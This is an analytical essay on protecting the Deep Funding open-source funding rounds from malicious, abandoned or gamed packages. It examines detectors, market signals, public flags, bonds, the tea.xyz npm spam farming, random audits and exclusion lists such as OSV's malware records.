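Results with language models also depend heavily on how people use them. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tried 13 models with different prompts and settings. In 51% of the combinations, most alerts were wrong. One model's score went from zero to perfect when the researchers changed only the setting that controls randomness.

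GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect throughout, but this test had only ten malicious packages and 93 good ones. Even with no false alarms in a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, or about 170 false alarms in the example. The good packages were also short, with at most 260 lines each. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to select packages for human review, but not to explain what a malicious package does, because the models often named the wrong behaviour.

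If the jury read the 240 highest-scoring edges, it could tolerate a false alarm rate of about 4.4%. Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught 83% of malicious packages at a nominal false alarm rate of 1% and 91% at 10%, so the jury would probably see just over four of the five barred packages. This estimate assumes these packages resemble ordinary new malware on PyPI. But a package that a seed's developers already use has probably survived some scrutiny, and one like xz-utils would be much harder to detect.

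A trial at a software company is closer to a funder's situation. Montaruli and colleagues monitored 1,596 releases of packages that the company used and got 46 false alarms in 37 days at the 10% setting. No attacks occurred during the trial, so it couldn't show how many the detector would catch.

Attackers can also adapt their packages to avoid detection. The same researchers rewrote malicious packages without changing what the code did, and the new versions evaded several leading detectors 87% of the time. An attacker can test a package against any openly available detector before publishing it.

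Deep Funding's operators have not reported scanning the graph for malware. A scan would take few resources and would probably find careless attacks, but not packages that are merely abandoned or that serve a harmful purpose.

### By market signal

In the 2025 market design, the jury periodically examines edges with volatile prices and edges that someone has paid to have evaluated. Yeung and colleagues do not say how large a price movement must be to prompt a review.

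A barred package with a small, stable price would probably never trigger a check. GG24's markets had attracted about $1,500 in trades when the organisers posted their update. Even if traders had spent all of it on dependencies, that would be 28 cents per edge, so most prices would stay near the AI's starting estimate.

Choosing a threshold is difficult for packages with low-priced tokens. A token for go-bip39, which has a weight of 0.0002, is worth a fiftieth of a cent. A rule based on percentage changes would send the package to the jury if that price doubled, but in a thin market a trade of a few cents could double it. A rule based on absolute changes would not flag the doubling.

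Volatility is also the wrong signal for detecting a hidden back door in a popular package. Traders may all agree that the package is useful, so its price stays steady. The price may fall sharply once the back door becomes public, but by then the organisers can learn about it from the news.

Someone can pay for an evaluation even if the price hasn't moved, but they need enough reason to do so. Suppose an evaluation costs $50 and a barred package has a weight of 0.02 on Prysm's list, worth $14. Removing it would give gnark-crypto, the biggest beneficiary in the earlier example, less than $3. A trader could profit by betting against the barred package before paying for the evaluation. But at two cents per token, the trader would need 2,500 full sets of tokens to recover the $50. This would tie up $2,500, more than everyone combined had traded in GG24, and selling so many tokens would push the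 price down.

A security company or a worried user might pay anyway. Yeung and colleagues intend the option mainly to discourage manipulation and expect people to use it rarely. They suggest paying jurors from forfeited bonds or outside funding.

The trial and GG24 both used markets, but volunteers and maintainers made the judgments. The organisers report no case in which a volatile price or a payment prompted a judgment, so this part of the design remains untested.

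### By public flag

Buterin has proposed letting anyone flag an edge they think is wrong. The jury would have to review the flagged edge, and would pay the flagger if it agreed and charge them if it didn't. The organisers describe nothing like this in the trial or GG24.

Suppose the reward is R, the penalty is D, and preparing a flag costs c in time. If the jury agrees with probability q, the flagger's expected profit is

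qR − (1 − q)D − c

so flagging pays when

q > (D + c) / (R + D)

With a reward of $100, a penalty of $20 and a cost of $10, the flagger needs at least a 25% chance that the jury will agree to break even. If jurors recognise half of barred packages and never condemn a good one, the flagger has to be at least 50% sure that the package is barred. If they recognise only one in five, even a flagger who is certain loses $6 on average. Flaggers therefore have the least incentive to report subtle attacks, unless they can produce evidence that makes the attacks obvious to jurors.

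The flagger also has to find a barred package. At $5 per edge, finding the first of the five by reading edges in random order would cost over $4,400 on average. Starting from the detector's 58 alerts would reduce that to about $50. A $100 reward could therefore pay people to sort through alerts, but not to search the whole graph by hand.

An arrangement of this kind works at PyPI without rewards or penalties. Security companies and independent researchers scan the registry, sort through the false alarms themselves, and report their findings to the administrators. Their main motive is probably publicity, according to Vu and colleagues. Deep Funding might attract some of the same people, although its graph is much smaller and less prominent.

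The reward can't be the same for every kind of barred package. A $100 reward for flagging each of the roughly 800 edges that may lead to abandoned packages would cost $80,000, more than all the money for dependencies. A large reward could also tempt someone to plant a bad package and then flag it, unless the person who proposed the package stood to lose more than the reward.

If every flag is guaranteed a review, someone could overwhelm the jury with flags. At a $20 penalty each, using up 240 reviews would cost $4,800. Spending that much to protect a $13 payment would make no sense, but a determined opponent might think it a cheap way to disrupt a $350,000 round.

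If a review costs $50, a $50 penalty would cover the cost of every mistaken flag, but it would also raise the confidence that an honest flagger needs from 25% to 40%. Increasing the reward to $200 would lower this to 24%. Jurors' time would still be limited, so the organisers might also raise the penalty as more flags arrive.

Larger rewards make speculative flags more attractive. At $200 and $50, flagging a good package pays if the jury wrongly agrees more than 24% of the time. Juries are unlikely to err that often on a claim that a package steals passwords, because jurors can ask to see the code that does it. But their verdict may be close to random on a claim that a privacy tool does more harm than good, so almost any such flag would pay.

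Rivals have an extra reason to flag because they share the money that a barred project loses. If the jury barred Foundry, which has 3.3% of the pool, a seed with 1% would gain about $119 on top of its $3,500. At the original reward and penalty, this lowers the confidence it needs to flag from one in four to about one in eight. Among dependencies the gains are usually only a few dollars, so they matter much less.

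A rival's flag may still be correct, and the rival may know the software better than any juror. The larger concern is that a rival could keep flagging the same honest project to waste its maintainers' time. The organisers could require new evidence before again reviewing a package that the jury has already cleared.

### Keeping some checks random

Targeted checks give a distorted picture of the graph as a whole. If the jury reads the detector's 58 alerts and finds five barred packages, 8.6% of what it read was barred. Applying that rate to all 5,314 edges would give about 460 barred edges instead of five. Checking only the largest payments could lead to an underestimate, since well-known packages may be cleaner than obscure ones.

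The organisers can correct for this if they know the chance that the jury would see each edge. As in importance sampling, they count each barred edge the jury finds as one divided by that chance. With 240 random dollars, a barred $140 edge counts as 2.6 edges and a barred $5 edge as about 59. The corrected estimate is right on average, but finding a single small barred edge changes it greatly.

This correction doesn't work for the other methods, because an edge below a detector's threshold has no chance of being checked, and nobody knows how likely a stranger is to flag a particular package or pay for its evaluation.

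Random checks fill this gap. The jury might spend 58 of its 240 checks on the alerts, 62 on random dollars and 120 on random edges that raised no alert. If one of those 120 were barred, the best estimate would be that the detector had missed about 44 barred edges. If all were clean, the detector could still have missed up to about 130, twice the upper limit that 240 random checks would give. The much better chance of finding the five seems worth that loss of precision.

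Markets also need random checks. Yeung and colleagues show that if the jury chooses at random which originality scores to evaluate, being chosen reveals nothing about a project, so the price can estimate how the jury would evaluate any project. The same reasoning applies to dependencies, but it fails when the jury chooses what to evaluate because of suspicion.

Suppose a package has a 1% chance of being malicious, and the jury would give it a weight of zero if it is and 0.02 otherwise. If the jury evaluates packages at random, a fair price is 1.98 cents. If checks instead reach half of malicious packages but only 2% of good ones, the chance of malice among evaluated packages is about 20%, so traders who get paid only after an evaluation would offer 1.6 cents. An honest package would lose about a fifth of its funding because of how the organisers chose their checks.

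The organisers could avoid this by settling trades only on the random checks and using the other checks only to decide whether to bar a package. A trader who discovered a barred package would then rarely profit from betting against it, but could still earn the reward for flagging it.

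## Whether the threat of a check deters people who want the money

The jury will leave most edges unread however the organisers choose their 240 checks. Rare checks can still protect the money if they change what people do beforehand. Tram inspectors check only a small share of passengers, yet most people buy a ticket, partly because the fine is many times the fare. Deep Funding also checks rarely, but so far it has no fine for anyone it catches.

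### What an attempt costs

Suppose someone wants to get a package that breaks the round's rules into the graph. They spend c on trying and gain g if the package gets paid. With probability q the jury catches it, and then they get nothing and also lose a bond, B. A bond is money that whoever proposes a package deposits, and loses if the jury judges the package unfit. Trying pays on average when

(1 − q)g − qB − c > 0

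If trying costs almost nothing, the bond that removes the profit is

B = g(1 − q)/q

When the chance of being caught, q, is 4.5%, the bond is about 21 times the gain. The table shows how quickly the bond shrinks as q rises.

| How the jury finds packages | Chance of being caught | Bond as a multiple of the gain | Bond for a $13 payment | Bond for a $140 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 random checks, half of bad packages recognised | 2.3% | 43 | $560 | $6,060 |
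| 240 random checks, all recognised | 4.5% | 21 | $275 | $2,960 |
| Checks on a fifth of all edges, all recognised | 20% | 4 | $52 | $560 |
| A detector that catches 83%, with the jury reading its alerts | 83% | 0.2 | $3 | $29 |

The economist Gary Becker made the general point in *Crime and Punishment* (1968): a society can save on policing by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. For a funding round, the formula has a convenient consequence. Suppose the jury would reject an applicant with probability p if it looked. With the bond above, the applicant's average profit, ignoring c, is

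g − qp(g + B) = g(1 − p)

because g + B equals g/q. This is exactly what the applicant would expect if the jury checked every package and there were no bond. Someone who is certain to fail expects nothing, and someone with a 99% chance of passing expects 99% of the payment.

The difficulty is the size of the deposit. At 5% interest, locking up $275 for six months costs about $7, more than half of the $13 that an honest maintainer would receive. If every dependency in the example needed a deposit of 21 times its payment, the total would be nearly $1.5 million, about four times the whole pool. Few volunteers would take part, and those who did would tend to have money to spare.

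With no bond, the worst outcome is no payment, so an attempt is profitable on average whenever its cost, c, is less than the expected payment, (1 − q)g. Better checking does little to deter attempts that are cheap enough. A farmer whose script spends a tenth of a cent on each attempt at a $13 payment would still make a profit if the jury caught 99% of the attempts.

The organisers do not describe a bond in GG24. Yeung and colleagues proposed that anyone who adds an edge to the graph should post a bond, and lose it if the package does not rank among the seed's top 128 dependencies, the only ones that would receive money. The organisers are considering a similar bond for new seeds in the next round, with a price that rises steeply as nominations come in, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*.

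Both proposals punish low value rather than malice or harm. The designers assume that earnings follow Zipf's law, so the second package earns half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and the last about 1/128 as much. On Prysm's $700 list, the package in 128th place would get about $1. A malicious package with a weight of 0.02 would rank about ninth and keep its bond, while an honest but obscure library in 129th place would lose its bond. To deter attackers, a package would also have to lose its bond if it were found to be barred.

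### Two years of farming at tea.xyz

Tea.xyz, the reward scheme behind much of npm's spam, shows how people behave when attempts take little effort and they lose nothing by failing. It set out to pay open-source developers in its own cryptocurrency. Max Howell, who created the package manager Homebrew, founded it with Timothy Lewis, and investors put in about $17 million, according to *what happened to tea* (2026).

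Howell, Borrel and colleagues describe a score called teaRank in *A Decentralized Protocol for Open-Source Developers to Capture the Value They Create*. teaRank builds on PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A package scores highly if many others depend on it, especially if those others also score highly. Projects above a threshold would receive tokens, and higher scores would earn more. An owner claimed a project by putting a wallet address in a file called tea.yaml in the project's repository.

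In standard PageRank, every page starts with a small score of its own and passes on most of its score, usually 85%, through its links. If someone publishes 1,000 empty packages that each depend only on one target, the target's score is about 851 times that of a package nobody uses. tea modified the method, so the real figure would differ. Howell and his co-authors wrote that PageRank's defences against spam worked less well for software, because developers supply most of the information about their own packages. They promised an algorithm that would isolate spam and left its details to a later paper.

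The scheme also provided for penalties. Reviewers called "tea tasters" would stake tokens on their reviews, and maintainers who ignored a reported fault would lose part of their own stake. But maintainers staked a portion of the rewards they had already received, so they put none of their own money at risk. If they staked a share s of a reward g and lost it with probability q, their average profit would be

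(1 − qs)g − c

A farmer who staked half the reward would therefore keep the other half even if a reviewer was certain to catch them.

tea opened a trial version in February 2024, in which users earned points that might later become tokens. It attracted more than 185,000 sign-ups but only 400 registered projects, according to Socket's *new crypto spam targets open source projects on github*. The security company Xygeni quotes a separate offer of $250,000 in grants for projects with a teaRank above 30, which gave farmers a number to aim for.

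At first, people proposed changes to other developers' repositories that would add a tea.yaml file with the wrong person's wallet address. Howell apologised and promised to stop this. When farmers could no longer do it, they began publishing masses of empty packages of their own, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *teaxyz causes open source software spam problems again*.

The figure of 15,000 junk packages comes from Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 15,000 packages to reward themselves with Tea 'tokens'*, published in April 2024. A data scientist at the company noticed a sudden rise in new packages that seemed to come from one person, and a colleague found tea.yaml files inside them. One developer had published 13,995 packages through several accounts, and another had published more than 1,000. The first developer told Sonatype that the effort had earned nothing.

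Other farmers concentrated on raising their scores. *Digital Detritus*, by another security company, Phylum, counted 13,375 npm packages registered with tea and 53,513 more that existed to depend on them. One registered package had 7,721 dependents. At the time, the points had no cash value and the tokens did not exist outside the trial.

Later that year Phylum randomly sampled 900 of the roughly 890,000 packages that had first appeared on npm since February. Phylum's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* (2024) classes about 72% of the sample as tea spam, which implies between 613,000 and 667,000 junk packages. This was a spot-check in the sense used for Deep Funding. It estimated the share of spam to within three percentage points but did not reduce the amount, and farmers were adding packages faster than npm removed them.

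The count of more than 150,000 comes from *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. On 24 October 2025, AWS researchers began using a new detection rule, combined with AI, to look for tea.yaml files, copied or minimal code, automatically generated names, and circular dependencies between packages. By 7 November, the rule had flagged thousands of packages. The researchers began reporting them to OpenSSF's database of malicious packages, and the total passed 150,000 by 12 November.

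Phylum's estimate for the middle of 2024 was already about four times Amazon's figure. Each company counted what its own method could find in its own period, so the two counts do not measure growth.

AWS called the campaign self-replicating, but Burckhardt (2025) disagreed in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*. The packages contained a publishing script that ran only if a person started it, and he traced them to about a dozen npm accounts. If he is right, even a deposit of $1 per package would have required about a dozen account holders to put down $150,000, while an honest developer publishing one package would have risked $1. The account holders would have lost the full $150,000 when npm removed their packages.

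tea responded in November 2025 by halting rewards for the affected period and promising new rules against spam. Howell said the protocol would cut farmers' rewards. *what happened to tea* found almost no work on the protocol's public code after that month, apart from copies of other projects' software that it needed for its blockchain. A filing from 2026, published in Blockworks' *Tea Protocol*, still describes teaRank and staking, along with a way for developers to sign in using the cryptographic keys they already have. Such keys help to show who controls a project, but a farmer can make new ones for free.

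Tokens went on public sale in September 2025. Official trading began on 4 June 2026, and the price fell 75% in the first hour. A week later, tea had not confirmed that participants in the trial would receive any tokens. Some farmers had worked for up to two years for a reward they might never receive, which made sense only because each attempt required so little of them.

### What carries over to a curated graph

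Most of tea's junk packages would earn nothing from Deep Funding. The money starts at 98 seeds and goes only to packages that those seeds use. If a thousand empty packages depend on one another and no seed depends on any of them, the payment formula doesn't include them.

To collect anything, a farmer has to persuade a seed's developers to add a package and use it, since Niemerg's AI agent was supposed to discard unused ones. Suppose this takes two hours of work that the farmer could have sold for $50 an hour. With a 4.5% chance of a check and no bond, the attempt is profitable only if the package would receive more than about $105. The average edge in the example pays $13. The curated graph therefore deters most people who want money because an attempt takes so much work, and the chance of a check adds very little to that.

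This protection depends on current payouts and costs. An edge that pays $13 a round is worth $130 if it survives ten rounds. An AI coding agent that can write plausible contributions to hundreds of projects might reduce the cost of each attempt to a few dollars. The farmers at tea switched methods within weeks when one stopped working, so Deep Funding should expect farmers to do the same if its pool grows.

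A seed's own developers could easily add a dependency by moving some of their code into a separate package that they control and having the seed depend on it. With a weight of 0.20 on a list like Prysm's, the package would bring them $140. Neither a malware scan nor a test for abandonment would flag it, because the code would be real and the seed would actually use it. The same developers might also be correcting the table of weights.

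Farmers who spammed tea had to say where to send the money, and the tea.yaml files they used for this made their packages easy to find. Drips also pays to an address in the repository, so Deep Funding's organisers could look for a single wallet that appears under many unrelated packages, though a careful farmer would use a new wallet for each one.

### Rewards with a floor of zero

A bond also answers a more general objection to rewarding results. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises it against impact markets, in which investors fund a charitable project early and later sell the credit for it to funders who like the outcome. The investors profit if the project does good, but if it does harm, the credit is worthless and they don't have to pay for the damage.

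The market pays the value of a project's outcome if that value is positive, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a project costs $20 and has an equal chance of doing $100 of good or $300 of harm. On average it does $100 of harm, so nobody should start it. But the investors expect to receive $50 and make a profit of $30. Charging them $60 whenever the project did harm would remove that profit. To make them bear the full consequences, the charge would have to be $300.

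One reply is that later funders know more than the original investors did, and can refuse to pay for a project that was reckless from the start, even if it happened to turn out well. Investors who expect this will stay away from such projects. But the original odds are often very hard to reconstruct, and a reckless project needs only one lenient funder. Projects that careful funders have already turned down are also the most likely to seek money in such a market.

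Another reply is that ordinary companies work the same way, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Societies accept this because people would otherwise be too afraid to try anything new. That seems right where the possible harm is about as large as the investment, but it is much less convincing where the harm could be thousands of times larger.

Denis, Dony and Matt, who were building such a market, changed their plans because of the warning. They continued a contest that was already under way but decided not to hold another the following month, and said they would contact Gitcoin and others about the problem.

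Deep Funding has the same floor, because a package's weight can't fall below zero. A maintainer who hands publishing rights to a stranger may get new features, more users and a higher weight. If the stranger is hostile, the users bear the damage, and the maintainer loses a payment of perhaps $13. A payment that small is unlikely to persuade anyone to take the risk. The objection would matter more if the payments were as large as a salary.

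A bond can't fully correct this in software. The harm from a hijacked package like axios doesn't depend on how much the package is paid, and no volunteer could deposit enough to cover it. A bond of 21 times the payment can make a false application unprofitable, but a careless maintainer would still bear almost none of the resulting harm.

### Two field tests of random audits

Economists have measured the effects of governments' random checks on people who handle public money. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road. Officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project. The others faced the usual chance of an audit, about 4%.

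After the villages built the roads, engineers dug out samples to estimate how much material had gone into them. Olken used these estimates and local prices and wages to work out what each road had cost, then compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. About 28% of reported spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, and about 19% in villages that expected an audit.

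The ordinary audit risk in that experiment was almost the same as the 4.5% in the GG24 example, and at that risk more than a quarter of the money disappeared. The experiment supports making checks certain, but it gives no evidence that a 4% chance deters anyone. Even when audits were certain, about two-thirds as much money went missing, probably because an auditor may be unable to prove anything and a finding may not lead to punishment. Officials also responded by giving more of the paid work to their relatives, which was harder for an auditor to object to.

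Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used records of 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities between 2003 and 2015. Because the lottery drew some municipalities more than once, they could compare those audited before with those facing their first audit.

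Municipalities that had been audited before had 8% less corruption than those that had not. This effect is smaller than Olken's, whose drop of eight or nine percentage points was nearly a third of the existing level. The 8% also excludes any deterrence from the audit lottery itself, since both groups could be drawn. A previous audit made later legal action about 20% more likely, and Avis and his co-authors attribute the fall in corruption mostly to politicians' fear of legal action, and less to fear of voters.

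The audits in both countries examined publicly known officials who would still be living there when the auditors came. The auditors could demand records, and prosecutors could act on what they found. A funding jury has neither power, and the owner of an npm account may be anonymous and can open another in minutes. Publishing the jury's verdicts would worry the developers of a well-known Ethereum project, but not someone with 13,995 packages and several accounts.

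In Indonesia, the villages also knew their chance of an audit before they spent the money. People respond to the chance they believe they face, and the organisers can raise that belief by announcing the chance or by acting on public flags. Predictable checks work against the organisers, because an applicant who knows that the jury reads only the lists of maintainers who joined a call will treat q as zero everywhere else.

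### Whether manipulation becomes profit for traders

Deep Funding's designers believe the market penalises gaming in a way the jury does not. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers argue that attempts to game the system make it more resilient, because when a project inflates its own price, whoever bets against it profits.

Their example of a project buying up its own UP tokens leaves out what the project gains. If the seed has 1% of the pool, raising its score from 80% to 100% lets it keep another $700. If it paid an average of 90 cents per token and the jury decides on 80%, it loses 10 cents on each token, so the manipulation is still profitable if it needs to buy fewer than 7,000 tokens.

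The defence is weaker for dependencies, whose tokens count only if the jury evaluates the list. Suppose the owner of a barred package buys its tokens on Prysm's list until the price reaches 0.20, which would pay the package $140. The jury evaluates five of the 98 lists at random, so Prysm's has a 5.1% chance of being picked. If the jury picks it, recognises the package and stops the payment, the owner loses the $140 and whatever the tokens cost. If the jury picks other lists, the trades on Prysm's list have no effect and the owner keeps the $140.

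The owner's possible loss on the tokens works as a bond, so the same formula applies. At a q of 5.1%, the loss has to be about 18.6 times the gain, or $2,600, before the manipulation stops being profitable. Traders had spent only roughly $1,500 in all of GG24's markets. Whether it would take $2,600 to push the price to 0.20 depends on how much money the organisers put into the market. The more they put in, the more expensive manipulation becomes, but honest traders also need more money to correct a bad starting price.

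The trader on the other side earns very little. In the design by Yeung and colleagues, a dollar buys claims on all 98 lists, and each of the five lists that the jury evaluates pays 20 cents per claim. A trader can split the claim on Prysm's list into tokens for its packages and sell the barred package's token for a fifth of the claim's value. This adds 4 cents if the jury evaluates that list and nothing otherwise, so the average profit is a fifth of a cent per dollar. To earn $50 for an hour spent investigating the package, the trader would have to tie up nearly $25,000.

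A trader who knows about the package could still push the price down with a few dollars if the market is thin. But traders bet on what the jury will decide, right or wrong. If the jury has an even chance of missing a hidden back door, and would give the package 0.20 if it missed it and 0 if it found it, the fair price is 0.10 and the package still collects $70.

There may also be no manipulator for traders to win money from. A malicious package's price can come from the AI's draft, without its owner having bought any tokens. Traders who correct that price then take their profit from the organisers' money, and the owner loses only the payment.

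The defence is strongest in the market for seeds. Seed tokens pay out whether or not the jury picks a particular project, so anyone who inflates a price can expect to lose money. The sums are also large enough to attract traders. At a price of 3.3%, Foundry would receive $11,550 before passing on its dependencies' share. Studying 98 projects is also much easier than studying 5,314 edges.

### People the threat does not reach

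The formula describes someone deciding whether to apply, but the owner of an abandoned package never makes that decision. The package is in the graph because a seed uses it. Its owner may have changed careers years ago and never heard of Deep Funding, so neither a bond nor a higher chance of a check can change what they do. By the earlier rough estimate, this is true of the owners behind about 800 edges, far more than any likely number of bad-faith applicants.

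Attackers do make decisions, but usually about larger sums. Suppose an attacker expects to steal $10,000 from the users of a package that would also receive $13 from the round, for a total gain of $10,013. At a q of 4.5%, deterring them would take a bond of about $212,000. Attackers can also avoid posting a bond by hijacking a package that someone else proposed.

Owners of packages that some people consider harmful are different, because they often apply openly and believe they deserve the money. With the break-even bond, developers of a privacy tool who see a 30% chance that the jury would reject it expect to keep 70% of the payment on average, but many would still decline to risk a deposit on a jury's opinion of their politics. A clear rule, published in advance, would deter ineligible owners without a bond, and eligible owners would not have to risk a deposit.

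For packages whose owners do not respond, the organisers could instead give the incentive to the seed's maintainers, who chose its dependencies and can replace them. The maintainers could lose part of their own payment whenever the jury evaluated their list and found a barred package they had failed to report. If the chance of an evaluation is 5.1% and their time is worth $50 an hour, the loss would have to be about $980 to justify an hour of looking, even if they were sure to find the package in that hour. This is about a third of the payment for a seed that keeps $2,800. If the jury evaluated every list, a loss of $50 would be enough.

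## Exclusion lists and delayed payment

Spot-checks, flags and bonds all depend on someone reading an edge, and nobody is likely to read all 5,314. A program can compare every package in the graph with an exclusion list in a few minutes. It finds only packages that someone has already reported, so funders have a reason to delay payment and give people more time to report them.

### What the lists record

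OpenSSF's public database is the obvious source for a list of malicious packages. OSV, a catalogue of security problems in open-source software, distributes the database's records under IDs that begin with MAL, and OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* explains how to look them up automatically. Each record lists a package, its registry and usually the malicious versions.

Records can appear quickly. OSV's *MAL-2025-180372* (2025) covers every version of teate-thy-sonic-femo, one of the junk packages from the tea.xyz farming. OpenSSF imported the record 21 minutes after Amazon's researchers reported the package.

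OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) wrongly listed one version of FastAPI, a popular Python toolkit for building web services, as malware. The record took about two and a half days to reach the database, and OpenSSF withdrew it seven hours after importing it. It was probably one of the 157 mistaken records from AWS that OpenSourceMalware describes, though some of those later turned out to be real malware. A funder who copied the list on the morning of 26 May 2026 and paid from that copy would have given FastAPI nothing.

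GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that GitHub publishes warnings from this database without human review because developers may be installing the package at that moment. A payment due in three months is much less urgent, so a funder can have someone check each match first. GitHub also halts an import that would create an unusually large number of warnings. A funder could apply the same rule to a list that suddenly bars fifty packages.

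Registry takedowns are another source. Registry staff delete packages they confirm are malicious, but OpenSSF noted when it launched its database that they often leave no public record of why. The funder may see only that a package has disappeared, which also happens when an author deletes it, so a disappearance is a reason to ask questions before paying.

GitHub's archived flag is the clearest sign that a package has been abandoned. When an owner archives a repository, the flag appears immediately and the repository is closed to further changes. Indexes such as Ecosyste.ms copy the flag along with the date of the last change. The flag is good evidence that the owner has stopped work, but many owners who lose interest never archive their repositories, and some archive a library because it is finished.

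Sanctions lists name people and organisations, sometimes with their wallet addresses. They generally don't name packages, so a funder can use them only once it knows who will be paid. The lists can lag behind events by years, and they change. The US Treasury added Tornado Cash in August 2022 and removed it in March 2025, so a payment that was illegal in one funding round could have been legal in the next. An unlisted wallet address is weak evidence that its owner isn't sanctioned, because anyone can create a new address for free.

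### Matching a record to a payee

A MAL record names a package on a registry, but Drips pays a repository, whose owner then chooses a wallet. A funder has to trace the package to the repository and then to the wallet without barring the wrong person.

Both the package's name and its registry have to match, because unrelated projects can use the same name on npm and PyPI. Registry labels can also differ between databases. GitHub found that OpenSSF's records use "PyPI" where GitHub's own database uses "pip". *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, notes that PyPI's rules allow new developers to take over unmaintained names, so a record may refer to somebody who no longer controls the package.

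Excluding packages by name without checking the version would punish the victims of hijackings. Suppose ten seeds use chalk, each passes $700 to its dependencies, and chalk has a weight of 0.05 on every list, so it should receive $350. Chalk's hijacked versions were available for about two hours, but a program that searches the records only for "chalk" would find a match and cancel the whole $350. The attacker would lose nothing, because none of that money was going to them. A rival could defund a project by briefly breaking into its registry account.

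Some projects would lose their funding repeatedly. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* lists two separate 2026 compromises of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to AI models.

A better rule would be to check whether clean versions of the package remain on the registry. If none remain, the package was probably malware from the start, and the funder can bar it. If some do, the funder can pause the payment until the maintainer has regained control. A person would still have to find out who published the bad version. Xz-utils, for example, had years of clean releases before one of its maintainers added a back door. GitHub also reports that some records contain no usable version, so a person would have to examine those too.

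Tracing a malicious package to its repository can lead the funder to exclude the wrong project. On npm, a package's publisher can normally set its repository link, and the registry doesn't verify it. An attacker who publishes a fake copy of chalk may well link to the real repository to look convincing. If the funder bars every repository that a malicious package links to, chalk loses its money because of the fake. The funder can avoid this by starting from the packages that seeds use and looking up each one in the database.

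One repository can also produce dozens of packages, so a record about one of them shouldn't automatically bar the rest. But if an attacker has claimed a payment, the funder should add the attacker's wallet to its own exclusion list, because the same wallet may appear under other packages and the two MAL records above contain no wallet addresses.

### Closing every path

Correcting one edge can leave a node with most of its funding. In one of Buterin's examples, a node receives 4.7% of the funding by two paths, and cutting the first path leaves it with 2.5%. Excluding the node sets every edge leading to it to zero, so it receives nothing.

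Cutting an edge can reduce a package's funding by less than the edge supplied. Suppose a project gives 20% of its dependency money to package X and 80% to package Y, and Y passes half of its share on to X. X then receives 60% in total, 20% directly and 40% through Y. If the funder cuts the direct edge and raises Y's share to 100%, X still receives half of the money through Y, so it loses only 10 percentage points although the edge supplied 20.

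GG24's graph has only two layers, so Y wouldn't pass its money on, but Drips can add further layers after the payment. According to Drips' *Claim your open-source project*, maintainers who claim a project list its dependencies, and Drips then automatically sends those dependencies a share of any money the project receives. If gnark-crypto's maintainers had assigned 10% to a barred package, $14 of their $140 would go there. The round's exclusion list wouldn't stop this, because the edge isn't in the round's graph. The organisers could check each project's settings before paying, but maintainers might change them later.

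The funder has to decide whether a barred package's dependencies should still receive money. If the package is malicious, they should not, because the attacker chose them and could list a second package they published under another name. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who hide malicious code in one package and then publish an innocent-looking one that depends on it. The study found only 28 packages linked this way among more than 23,000, but paying the dependencies of barred packages would give attackers a new reason to do this.

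There is a good case for passing an abandoned package's money on to the libraries it depends on, since the seeds still run their code. If the package would have received $140 and had an originality score of 60%, the funder would withhold $84 and pass on $56. But GG24 sets originality scores only for seeds, so the organisers would have to score every abandoned dependency themselves. Stopping the money at the barred package is the simpler default, and widely used libraries will usually be paid through other seeds. An abandoned seed is a reasonable exception because the organisers already have all the numbers they need to pass its money on.

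### Reassigning the money

When packages are barred, the funder can share their money among the rest of the list by dividing the remaining weights by 1 − b, as before, where b is the total weight of the barred packages. If abandoned packages made up 15% of a list, barring them would give each of the others about 18% more. If a seed's only dependency is barred, b is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so the funder has to send the money somewhere else.

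Rescaling keeps the money among the packages the seed relies on, as intended. But it also lets rivals profit from a ban, as flags do. On Prysm's list, the owner of a package with a weight of 0.10 would gain $17.50 by getting gnark-crypto banned.

The alternative is to return the money to the funder, which removes that incentive. The funder then gains from each ban, but $140 is unlikely to tempt an organisation giving away $350,000. Returning the money is also easier when the ban comes late. If the organisers ban a $14 package after paying the other 69 on its list, rescaling would require 69 more payments averaging 20 cents.

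Returning the money therefore looks better for bans that follow a rival's flag or come after the first payments. Rescaling works well for packages the organisers remove before the market opens. The market needs rescaled weights in either case, because a full set of tokens has to pay out a dollar even when the banned package's token pays nothing.

### Estimating what the lists miss

A funder can estimate how many bad packages are missing from its exclusion lists by checking how much two of the lists overlap. This method is called capture–recapture, after biologists' practice of marking some of the fish in a lake and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked.

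Suppose list A contains 12 of the packages in the graph and list B contains 10, with six on both. The lists contain 16 different packages between them. B includes half of A's packages, so if B is equally likely to include any bad package, it has found about half of them all, and the total is about 20. Chapman's formula adjusts this for small numbers. With L1 and L2 as the lengths of the lists and a as the number of packages on both,

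N = (L1 + 1)(L2 + 1) / (a + 1) − 1 = (13 × 11) / 7 − 1 ≈ 19

*Hepatitis A surveillance* used this formula to estimate the number of hepatitis cases from two sets of health records. The paper's formula for the margin of error gives a 95% range of about 14 to 25 packages here. The lists already contain 16, so they could be missing between zero and nine.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a package neither more nor less likely to be on the other. The overlaps that Zhou and colleagues counted among ten lists of malicious packages show how badly this assumption can fail. The table applies Chapman's formula to four pairs of lists, the first three from industry sources and the last from academic collections, one of which is *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020).

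| Pair of lists, with their lengths | Packages on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk (1,545) and Tianwen (3,201) | 244 | about 20,000 |
| Tianwen (3,201) and Phylum (7,311) | 539 | about 43,000 |
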